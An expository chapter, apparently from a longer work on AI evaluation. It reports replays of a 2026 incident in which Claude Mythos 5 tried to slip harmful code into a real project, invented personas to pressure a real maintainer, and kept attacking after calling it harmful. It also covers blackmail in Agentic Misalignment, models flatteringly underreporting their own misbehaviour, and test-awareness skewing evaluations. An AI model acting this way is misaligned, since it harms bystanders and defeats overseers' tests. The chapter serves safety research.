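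## Re-running a past decision

Deployment simulation is used to predict how a model will behave once it is released. Simulation can also help an investigator find out why a model did something and whether it would do it again. She can restore the context in which the model made its decision, change some of the information it had, and re-run it to see whether it makes the same decision.

UK AISI re-ran a past decision after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026 the institute was measuring how well AI models can break into computer networks, and asked them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately left the models connected to the internet, and that they ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking. According to AISI (2026), in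 the worst case Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, to accept it. The attempt failed and caused no real-world harm. In August, AISI disclosed that a review of all 122 runs had found 19 actions outside the exercise. These came from ten runs, nine of them by Mythos 5.

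In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and described them as part of the simulation. It may have believed this, in which case better information should have stopped it, or it may have called them simulated because that allowed it to continue. When the institute disclosed the incident, its researchers did not yet know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The original record shows only what the model wrote, so the researchers had to run the decision again with different information to find out whether the model's stated belief had affected its decision.

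### Rebuilding the moment before the act

Järviniemi and colleagues published the institute's re-run on 23 October 2026. It relies on *compaction*, a common way to keep a long task within a model's limited context. The model periodically summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary alone. The researchers produced such a summary from the original record, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the harmful code. The summary covered the task, what the model had found and done, and what it planned to do next.

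In its summary, Mythos 5 used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services. The researchers replaced these with neutral words in every version they used. They then wrote 16 further edits. Some added that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, or that the attack would affect real people. Others added that the maintainer was not an authorised target, or that the attack would not help the model reach its goal. A few removed details that models had cited as evidence of a simulation.

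In one set of runs, the model resumed its task from an edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a second model without internet access made up the replies from the first model's tools, based on the original record. A classifier then judged whether the first model had continued the attack, and preparing a further step counted as continuing. Each model resumed the task 25 times with no edits, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16, for 225 runs in all. In the other set, the researchers gave the model the same summaries but asked it directly whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise and whether it would harm a real person.

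These runs use the agent's original weights, but with new random draws and a shortened, altered version of the real situation. Even the version with none of the 16 edits differs from the original, because it lacks the misleading words from the model's own summary. The re-run can therefore show that the attack continues without those words, but not how much they contributed in July.

### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

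After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It went on attacking all the same. With all 16 edits in place, it continued in every observed sample. (Twenty-five runs without an exception are still compatible with a model that would stop up to 11% of the time.)

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack the maintainer and to undo what it had already done. The model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. But the prohibition had a large effect compared with the 16 edits, which had never stopped the model. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an instruction would normally come from the user or the system prompt, where a model might give it more weight.

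One could object that the edited summaries contradicted themselves, because they described the maintainer as a stranger outside the exercise but still listed further steps against the maintainer in the plan. A model that followed the plan was following part of its notes, and in at least one run Mythos 5 remarked on the contradiction. This makes the result a less clear case of knowing that something is wrong and doing it anyway. It hardly excuses the model, though, since an agent whose notes conflict about whether it is about to harm a stranger has strong reason to stop and check.

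The gap between answer and action is also less paradoxical than it sounds. The model that answers and the model that acts have the same weights and the same summary, but one has just read a question about harm and the other has just been told to get on with a task. In the runs where the models attacked, their visible reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Often, then, the direct question raised a matter that the acting model never considered in writing. For an investigator, this means that she cannot learn what a model would have done by asking it whether the act was wrong. (Asking a model to forecast its own choice is a different test.)

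The wording of the question also affects the result. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

### Reasons that all pointed one way

The researchers looked for signs that Mythos 5 had reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion. They collected 15 kinds of argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and judged all of them invalid. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which Mythos 5 took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI planted by the designers, but many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes argued that the environment had to be artificial because the system clock showed the year 2026, although it really was 2026.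 It also argued that the maintainer could not be a real stranger because no responsible exercise would require an attack on one, but this assumes that the exercise required the attack.

Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Carelessness alone should also have produced some clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, but the researchers found none.

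They also interrupted Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 edits to ask it about the maintainer. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 more often answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it complete the exercise. New evidence does not seem to explain this change. Another model, shown only the tool calls and their results, judged that they were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a link in one.

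Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in *motivated reasoning*, meaning here that its reasoning favored whichever conclusion would let it finish the task acceptably. They suspect that training rewarded this habit because it helped models complete their tasks, but they had too little information about the training to test this.

In the re-run, a language model made up the maintainer's replies, so the maintainer really was simulated. A model that said so was right about the re-run, even though the maintainer in the original incident was real. The researchers therefore learn more from the quality of the model's reasons than from its answer. In one experiment, they let the models investigate for several turns before answering. Mythos 5 never concluded that the maintainer was real, while the other models did so in most runs. But the researchers concede that it is unclear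 what a sensible investigator should have concluded in that environment.

### Other models and other tasks

The re-run tested other models as well as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. These were Anthropic's Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

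All these runs start from one incident. To find out how common the behaviour is, the researchers also wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each specifies a permitted target and begins with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it stopped short.

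| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

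GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no practical way forward, so it might do worse in an easier exercise. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never went this far in the new exercises, but they often continued the attack from July. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since preparation counted as continuing in the re-run. The starting point probably matters too, because the models took over an attack from the July summary that Mythos 5 had already begun, whereas in the new exercises they would have had to start one themselves. A re-run that begins just before the final act may therefore show what a model does with a plan it inherited, but give little evidence of whether it would have formed that plan.

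A similar gap between answer and action appears in work unrelated to hacking. *SayDo*, the benchmark with simulated robots, contains eleven tasks in which an ordinary instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one, a colleague asks for everything that needs cooling to be put in the fridge, but one item is a Salmonella culture and the fridge is for chemicals. The settings range in realism from one where the model reads about the scene and recommends what a robot should do to one where it controls a simulated arm step by step. The information that reveals the hazard is available in every setting.

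Across six models, the rate of hazardous actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the models controlled the arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. The rise came entirely from the three models with downloadable weights; two models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic showed no measurable increase. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the models pointed out the danger before acting. Whether the model advised a robot or played the robot itself made no measurable difference. Of the episodes in which the model acted over many turns, 43% were unsafe, compared with 21% of those with a single answer. Eleven tasks are too few to show which change in the setting matters most, but for some models, what they say in chat is clearly a poor guide to what they will do when they are in control.

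### Why GPT-6 Astra was left out

Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the main analysis of the incident because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. In the 100 exercises, it stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and every other model in fewer than 10%. In the re-run of the July incident, Mythos 5 raised the possibility in 9% of runs.

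The same simulation was therefore faithful enough to study one model but not another. Investigators cannot tell whether a re-run is faithful enough by comparing the simulated files and services with the real ones, because the answer depends on the model being tested. If Astra had attacked the maintainer in July, the institute could have rebuilt the scene just as carefully and still not known how to interpret the result. Of the three OpenAI models, the more recent ones were also more likely to suspect a simulation, so future incidents may be harder to explain.

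An investigator also needs more fidelity for re-running a past decision than for many other purposes. If she only wants to know whether a model can carry out an attack, the model's beliefs about its surroundings may not matter much. But the investigation of the July incident was about those beliefs, and a fake-looking tool reply would change the belief that the edits were supposed to control.

The researchers kept Astra in the set of 100 exercises, but its 32% result is hard to interpret. They note that the attacks went beyond its instructions even if it believed the whole world was simulated. The attacks are therefore evidence that Astra disregards the limits of a task, but weaker evidence that it would harm a real person.

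### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, based on replays of the full transcript of the incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, from one point in that transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The July attack was therefore likely from that point, but not certain.

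Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack began to warn that its actions could harm real people, the rate fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when given explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this "momentum". After several steps, the model treated its approach as sound because of its own progress notes.

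The drop to 13% is compatible with the institute's finding that 16 edits changed nothing, because the institute's summary begins after Mythos 5 had already taken several steps against the maintainer. Its runs therefore resemble Anthropic's later condition, where the two analyses agree. An investigator who replayed only the late stage would have concluded that information has no effect on this model, while the early stage alone would have suggested that a warning was nearly enough.

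Anthropic had used the same method in September on earlier incidents, in which its models reached real systems from exercises that were supposed to be sealed off. In July, the company had explained the incidents by saying the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. After the replays, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

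The three incidents it studied in depth turned out to have different causes:

- Mythos 5 had insisted that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs of reality made it admit possible harm more often but barely changed what it did, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. When fresh copies of the model saw single tool results without the history, they were much more likely to recognise a real system.
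- Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised a real company but assumed that it was a permitted target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.
- An unreleased research model had stopped once it realised that its target was real. In most replays it carried on, so its good behaviour in the incident may have been luck.

The research model's case best shows why a single record is not enough. Someone who read only the original transcript would have thought the model more restrained than it usually is. In the Opus 4.7 case, replays showed that the missing fact that mattered was about permission rather than reality.

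Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted any of this. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time. In the institute's 100 exercises, the rates were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The two sets of tests differ in design and scoring, which affect the rates so much that neither set shows how often these models would take such actions in reality.

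The two October analyses are separate but not fully independent. They come from the organisation that ran the test and the company that made the model, and the researchers discussed their findings with each other. The institute is also sharing its transcripts with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent review. For the earlier incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and permission to question Anthropic's staff.

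### Does suspicion change what a model does?

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, provides the best-known figures on this question. In its scenario, a model with access to a company's e-mail learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it called the situation real, and in 6.5% of those in which it called it a test.

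The difference is large, but it is a correlation, because the model's own judgement determined which runs counted as real. In some runs the model may have read the e-mails more carefully, which could have made it notice how neatly they fitted together and also made it more cautious for other reasons. The plot contained plenty to notice. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Lynch on how the team closed off harmless options, for example by adding that the chief executive was on a plane and could not be reached. The same article reports UK AISI's complaint that many studies of this kind lack control conditions. Here, a control would have meant randomly giving the model either evidence that the situation was real or evidence that it was staged, then comparing what it did.

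*SayDo* reports a similar correlation. Each of the three models with downloadable weights was unsafe less often in episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of episodes with suspicion and 39% of those without. This difference may overstate the effect of suspicion. Models suspected a test more often when they gave a single answer than when they worked over many turns, and they were safer in that setting anyway. The comparison appears to pool all the settings, in which case some of the difference is due to the setting. Suspicion also does not always lead to caution. In one episode, DeepSeek's model poured bleach into acid after deciding that it was in a simulated test and guessing that the testers wanted it to do so.

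The replays come closer to an experiment because the researchers chose what the model would read. They found a large effect on Mythos 5 before the attack began and almost none afterwards. But the edits did not change one belief in isolation. A note that real people may be harmed makes the world seem real, but it also reminds the model that harm matters. Separating the two effects would require one note that warns of harm without claiming the world is real, and another that indicates the world is real without mentioning harm. The replays also changed only the model's beliefs about its surroundings and about permission, not its suspicion that someone was testing its conduct, so the evidence on the effect of that suspicion is still correlational.

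Bad behaviour can also lead a model to suspect a simulation. Mythos 5 may have called people simulated partly because it was already attacking them. Throwing out every run in which the model calls its victims fake, as testers are tempted to do, would have excluded the July incident, where the victims were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has called its surroundings simulated. They also cite OpenAI's finding that signs of simulation awareness appeared in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. On its own, that figure is weak support, since it means that models seldom mistake ordinary work for a simulation. The incidents are better support, because the models made that mistake repeatedly while on the real internet.

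A small calculation shows how awareness can push a result up or down. Suppose a model would do a certain harmful thing in 10% of real cases. If it thinks the victims are simulated, the rate rises to 30%, and if it thinks someone is testing its conduct, the rate falls to 2%. In a set of simulated runs, 20% contain the first suspicion, 50% the second and 30% neither. The measured rate is

0.2 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 10%

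which is exactly right, by luck. Now suppose that the next model has the same tendencies but is better at recognising tests, so that 80% of its runs contain that suspicion, 10% contain the other and 10% neither. Its measured rate is 5.6%. The testers would report that harmful behaviour had almost halved, though the new model is no safer.

Something like this may have happened with Anthropic's newer models. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The later models did so much more often, and they also attacked far less. After reading the re-run transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues think that Opus 5.5's suspicion of a test generally led it not to attack, so they don't credit the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026),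 Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training. In its September study, adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. But that experiment measured how the model reasons, so it doesn't show how much of the fall in attacks came from models recognising the test.

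## Models that predict their own choices

The cheapest way to simulate a model is to ask it what it would do. A tester who wants to know whether an AI clerk would delete audited records can describe the order in a few sentences and read the reply. She needs no imitation office, and no records are at risk. The clerk has to forecast its own choice, which is different from judging whether an act is harmful. (Mythos 5 judged correctly in the re-run of the July incident and attacked anyway.)

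A model might be unusually good at predicting its own choices, because the same weights produce both the forecast and the decision. It could perhaps work through the decision internally and report the result, which a model with different weights could not do. A model has *privileged access* to its behaviour if it can know things about itself that an equally well-informed outsider cannot. Without such access, the clerk's forecast is only an opinion about how AI systems behave, and the tester could have asked another model instead.

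### Ask first, then check

Much of the later research builds on an experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). They showed a model a prompt, such as a number sequence to continue, and asked whether the next number it gave would be even or odd. In a separate conversation, they gave it the sequence alone and checked whether its prediction was right. They also asked models to predict the second letter of their answer, or whether they would pick the option that made more money. They asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and respond to the prompt directly. The model had to reply without first writing out its reasoning.

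A correct forecast alone does not show privileged access, since many models would continue the sequence in the same way. The researchers therefore trained two models on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then asked both to predict the first model's answers to new kinds of prompt. If the second model does worse despite this training, the first model is presumably using information that is not in the examples.

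Meta's Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%. Models trained on their own behavior also estimated probabilities better. For example, if Llama would name a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, the second letter of its answer has a 70% chance of being "a". Llama estimated such probabilities much more accurately after training on itself than GPT-4o did after training on Llama.

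In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of another model's answers, with no new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35% of the time and the old behaviour 22% of the time.

The models needed the training to predict their own choices. Before it, they did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Even after it, they could not predict the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model forecasts by internally simulating the decision and reporting the result. That would explain the failure, since a model can't simulate the hundreds of tokens in a review before giving a one-word forecast.

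Models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. This task is closer to what a safety tester wants to know than predicting the second letter of a word. Binder and colleagues concede that the tasks on which models did well have no practical use, since anyone who wants the answer can run the model.

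### Comparison with a near twin

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, which may be the only reason each predicts itself better than the other model predicts it. A fairer test would compare a model's predictions about itself with those of a nearly identical model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) made this comparison with 21 open-weight models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start training, which gave them different weights.

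The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. For each pair, they measured which sentence a model was more likely to produce, and by how much. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. They then checked how well each model's answers matched its own probabilities and those of every other model.

Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched another model's probabilities more closely the more alike the two models were. Being the same model had no detectable added effect, since the answers matched a nearly identical model's probabilities about as well as the model's own. They did not train the models to predict themselves, so their result does not refute that of Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly without such training. It does show that a model has given only weak evidence of privileged access if it predicts itself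 better than a very different model does.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) add the condition that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a looser definition to showing a patient a thermometer and asking whether he has a fever, since anyone else in the room could also answer correctly by reading it.

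In one experiment, four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Other models that read the sentences judged the temperature at least as accurately, and no model did better than chance.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports a similar problem in experiments on internal states. In one type of experiment, researchers sort texts by the activations they produce in a model, and the model has to learn the sorting from examples. Singh and colleagues matched the models' accuracy with simple classifiers that used only the input. In another type, a model has to notice when researchers have directly altered its activations. Four models often reported such an alteration when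 only the wording of a prompt had pushed them towards an idea.

Singh and colleagues also require a model to represent its own internal states as internal states, not just use them. A tester who only wants a forecast can drop this requirement. If the model silently ran through the decision and reported the outcome correctly, she would not need it to have any concept of its own activations.

### Nine kinds of behaviour

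The largest test of whether models can forecast behaviour that matters for safety comes from Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, published in September. They used nine behavioural evaluations:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving up a correct answer when the user insists on another
- choosing exam answers that the model believes wrong but that earn more points
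- using forbidden tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking company policy as an airline's customer-service agent
- handing the airline's customers over to a human
- blackmail, leaking or letting someone die when the model's goals are under threat.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the third evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is the share of correct answers that the model gives up under pushback. The model forecasts its rate for every subject, and the score is the correlation between the forecast and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means the forecasts don't help predict where the model is more likely to give in. A model that forecasts 0% for every subject scores 0.

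The researchers tested six small to mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. They settled their main claims before scoring the final set of conditions. The table gives average correlations.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
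| The model on itself, with its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate analyst model, with the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models on themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

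Direct self-report therefore barely helps predict where a model will misbehave. The model predicts better when it sees the exact questions, but it does just as well when asked about "capable AI agents in general" rather than about itself. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error.

The average of other models' answers has an unfair advantage, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual answers. In a more direct comparison that avoids this problem, Blandfort and Pawar checked each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour, so they predicted the model's own behaviour only slightly better.

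This might be because the models had little individual behaviour to predict. On the exam questions, models find the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation is specific to one model. But in the company policy evaluations that share is about 97%, and the correlation was still just 0.11 even when the model saw the exact opening of the task. This correlation is uncertain, since each model had only seven test conditions and had to predict a long conversation from its opening.

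The frontier models were not detectably better at direct self-report than the smaller ones. Their advantage was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Forecasts based on the exact questions contained a little information that the other models' behaviour did not, mainly about bias and giving in to users. This may reflect some self-knowledge, but Blandfort and Pawar point out that skill at reading the questions could also explain it.

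They also ran the models on newly written scenarios that resembled the originals. This was their most expensive method, yet its average correlation was only 0.14. The correlation was 0.56 on the blackmail and leaking scenarios but low on most of the others. Running the right agent in a somewhat different situation can therefore predict its behavior less well than guessing what it would do in the actual situation.

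### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself changes its forecast but doesn't make it more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. For example, a model that forecasts that AI agents would misuse a tool 25% of the time might forecast 10% for itself. When models could see the exact questions, the gap shrank to nine points. On the exam questions, where a high rate reflects well on a model, models forecast higher rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is less secure than the claims they had fixed in advance.

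On some evaluations the models denied nearly everything. When asked how often they would use forbidden tools, they underestimated their measured rate by 42 percentage points on average. The researchers also tried a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which the model reads a list of acts and reports only how many it would commit. This did no better than chance, which counts against the idea that models know their own rates but don't admit them. However, the researchers could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

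So a model's "I would not do that" is poor reassurance. If a tester cannot run the model, Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking about AI agents in general, or measuring a similar model. The general question avoids much of the bias, but it cannot help a tester choose between two clerks, because the answer is not specific to either of them.

### Evidence that models know something

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that models with no training in self-prediction predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. In one task, a model predicted which word would appear at a given position in its reply, such as the fifth. In another, it wrote clues from which a fresh copy of itself had to guess a secret word. Across four such tasks, an advantage as large as the one observed would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

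But the outsiders were again quite different models, so similarity could explain the advantage. Two copies that associate words in the same way will interpret each other's clues correctly even without self-knowledge.

Naphade and colleagues also asked models to forecast, without reasoning, how they would decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its considered decisions than its snap answers were. In a different model, the researchers found that the forecasting question spread attention more widely over the text, which they think leads to more careful analysis. If so, the forecasts may be closer simply because the question makes a model consider the dilemma more carefully, which another model could also do.

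Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, offer stronger evidence. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, exam questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and asked how its answer would change without the hint. They ran the model with and without the hint to find the correct replies, then trained it on them. Training also changed how the model answered the exam questions, so some of those replies were no longer correct.

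The trained model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, even though nobody had given it examples of the new behaviour. Where the two behaviours conflicted, the explanations agreed with the new one 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about judging users' conduct and 63% in one about refusing requests.

The researchers also trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. This copy explained the changed model's behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model itself. The result largely answers the objection about similarity, because the copy was closely related to the changed model and had been trained on the same behaviour. When the researchers altered the changed model's activations at various points, its answers and explanations tended to shift together, which suggests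 that it uses some of the same computation for both.

The effect appeared only when Guo and colleagues kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones during training. Without that constraint, the model explained its former behaviour better than its current behaviour. Without any training in explanation, it was right 14% to 18% of the time. Each model learned only one narrow task.

### Why the results differ

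Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the models had to predict. Guo and colleagues, like Binder and colleagues, asked about the response to a single prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many prompts. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model reading a single prompt already computes much of what determines its response, so training can teach it to report the result. How often it gives in across a hundred law questions follows from its weights, but it doesn't compute that rate when it reads a question about it.

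They also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but their predictions did not improve broadly. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. Guo and colleagues saw the same thing when they removed the restraint on ordinary answers.

The difference in task cannot explain everything. The grammar questions in Song and colleagues' study also concerned particular sentences, and there the models had no advantage over nearly identical models. The models in that study had no special training, which also seems to matter. There is good evidence that training can teach a model to report how it responds to a particular short prompt. Models can also report some general tendencies they acquired in training. In a 2025 experiment described by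 Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give different features randomly chosen levels of importance when classifying cases, and the models then reported those levels accurately. But Blandfort and Pawar found little sign of such self-knowledge across their nine evaluations, and their models' forecasts for long tasks were mostly poor. The work of an AI clerk that reads messages, searches files and then decides about some records is much closer to the tasks on which self-prediction fails.

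### Calling a copy instead of imagining one

A model sometimes has to predict what it would decide with less information. For example, to decide fairly on a loan, it may have to disregard the applicant's race. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models can work out what they would have decided without knowing such a fact.

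The researchers wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, each in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus one version that mentioned neither. The last version shows exactly what the model decides when it isn't told these facts, which nobody can find out about a human judge who already knows them. The researchers measured how far the other answers were from this one in the log odds of "yes". On this scale, a shift of 3.85 turns a 50% chance of "yes" into 98% or 2%.

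| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer only the redacted version in this conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the model's answers further from its blind ones, and asking it to imagine its own ignorance moved them furthest. The instructions partly reduced the average bias towards some groups, but a model can be even-handed on average and still decide many individual cases differently than it would have blind.

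The formula a = F(θ, x, r) shows why imagining fails. The model is instructed to give the output of F on a context without race and gender, but it still has to compute F on a context that contains both, plus the instruction. In the fourth row, the conversation also included the redacted text, but the earlier version still affected the answer. A fresh copy receives only the redacted context, so it makes the blind decision itself instead of estimating it. A more capable model may not be much better at imagining, because, as Christian and Mazor point out, the decisions it has to simulate are also more complex.

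They therefore gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the model and returns the reply. The models used it in at most 35% of cases, and often badly. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either outright in its calls, but a third of the calls still included words such as "he" or "she". Sometimes a model left out the question, as though the copy had already read the conversation.

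For the main test, the researchers wrote the redacted prompts themselves and gave the models the copies' answers. The models mostly adopted these answers. Their decisions were closer to the blind ones than when they received no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained. Running the copy reveals the blind decision by construction, so the experiment's contribution is to show that the models usually accept the result.

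### When the model overrules its copy

The models accepted a copy's answer less often when it went against the user. Christian and Mazor gave them 60 disputes, each with the user's side and the other person's side, and asked who was right. The copy received the same two accounts under neutral labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed its copy 83% of the time when the copy favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not. Qwen showed a similar pattern. Both models still favoured the user after receiving the copy's answer, but much less than without it.

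The researchers conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly biased, since they could see an unbiased answer. The results would also fit a model that treats the copy's answer as a second opinion and weighs it against its own judgement, which already leans towards the user. Such a model would overrule the copy more often when the copy disagrees with the user, without intending to favour the user.

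The copy's decision does not settle what the real agent will do, since the real agent knows more than the copy did. The decision may give the real agent a reason to do the same, but only if the missing facts ought to make no difference, and running the copy cannot establish that. Christian and Mazor themselves note that fairness sometimes requires knowing a fact about someone. If the clerk asked a fresh copy whether to delete some old records and left out the audit, the copy might well answer yes. That answer would accurately predict what the clerk would do without knowing about the audit, but it would be a bad reason to delete the records.

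## Offers to a future AI that are tried out in simulation

Suppose an AI with aims of its own has taken control of the world and is deciding whether to leave humanity alive. Nobody on Earth can stop it or offer it anything it couldn't take. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on an internet message board that people might still have some influence over it. If a friendly civilisation runs many simulations of AIs in this position, and treats each one according to what it does to its humans, the AI can't be sure it isn't one of them. It may then spare humanity for its own benefit, even if it is real.

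Nelson's blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) points out that a philosopher had already published a similar argument about a human. In Elga's story, from 2004, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a fortress that nobody can attack. He then gets a message from the Earth's defenders. They have made an exact duplicate of him, in a duplicate of the fortress, and will torture the duplicate if it tries to fire. Dr. Evil can't tell which of the two he is. Elga concluded that he should give up his plan, but was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion. Nick Bostrom later discussed Nelson's idea briefly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name *anthropic capture*. (Anthropic reasoning is reasoning about which of several possible observers one is.)

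### Ten planets for one

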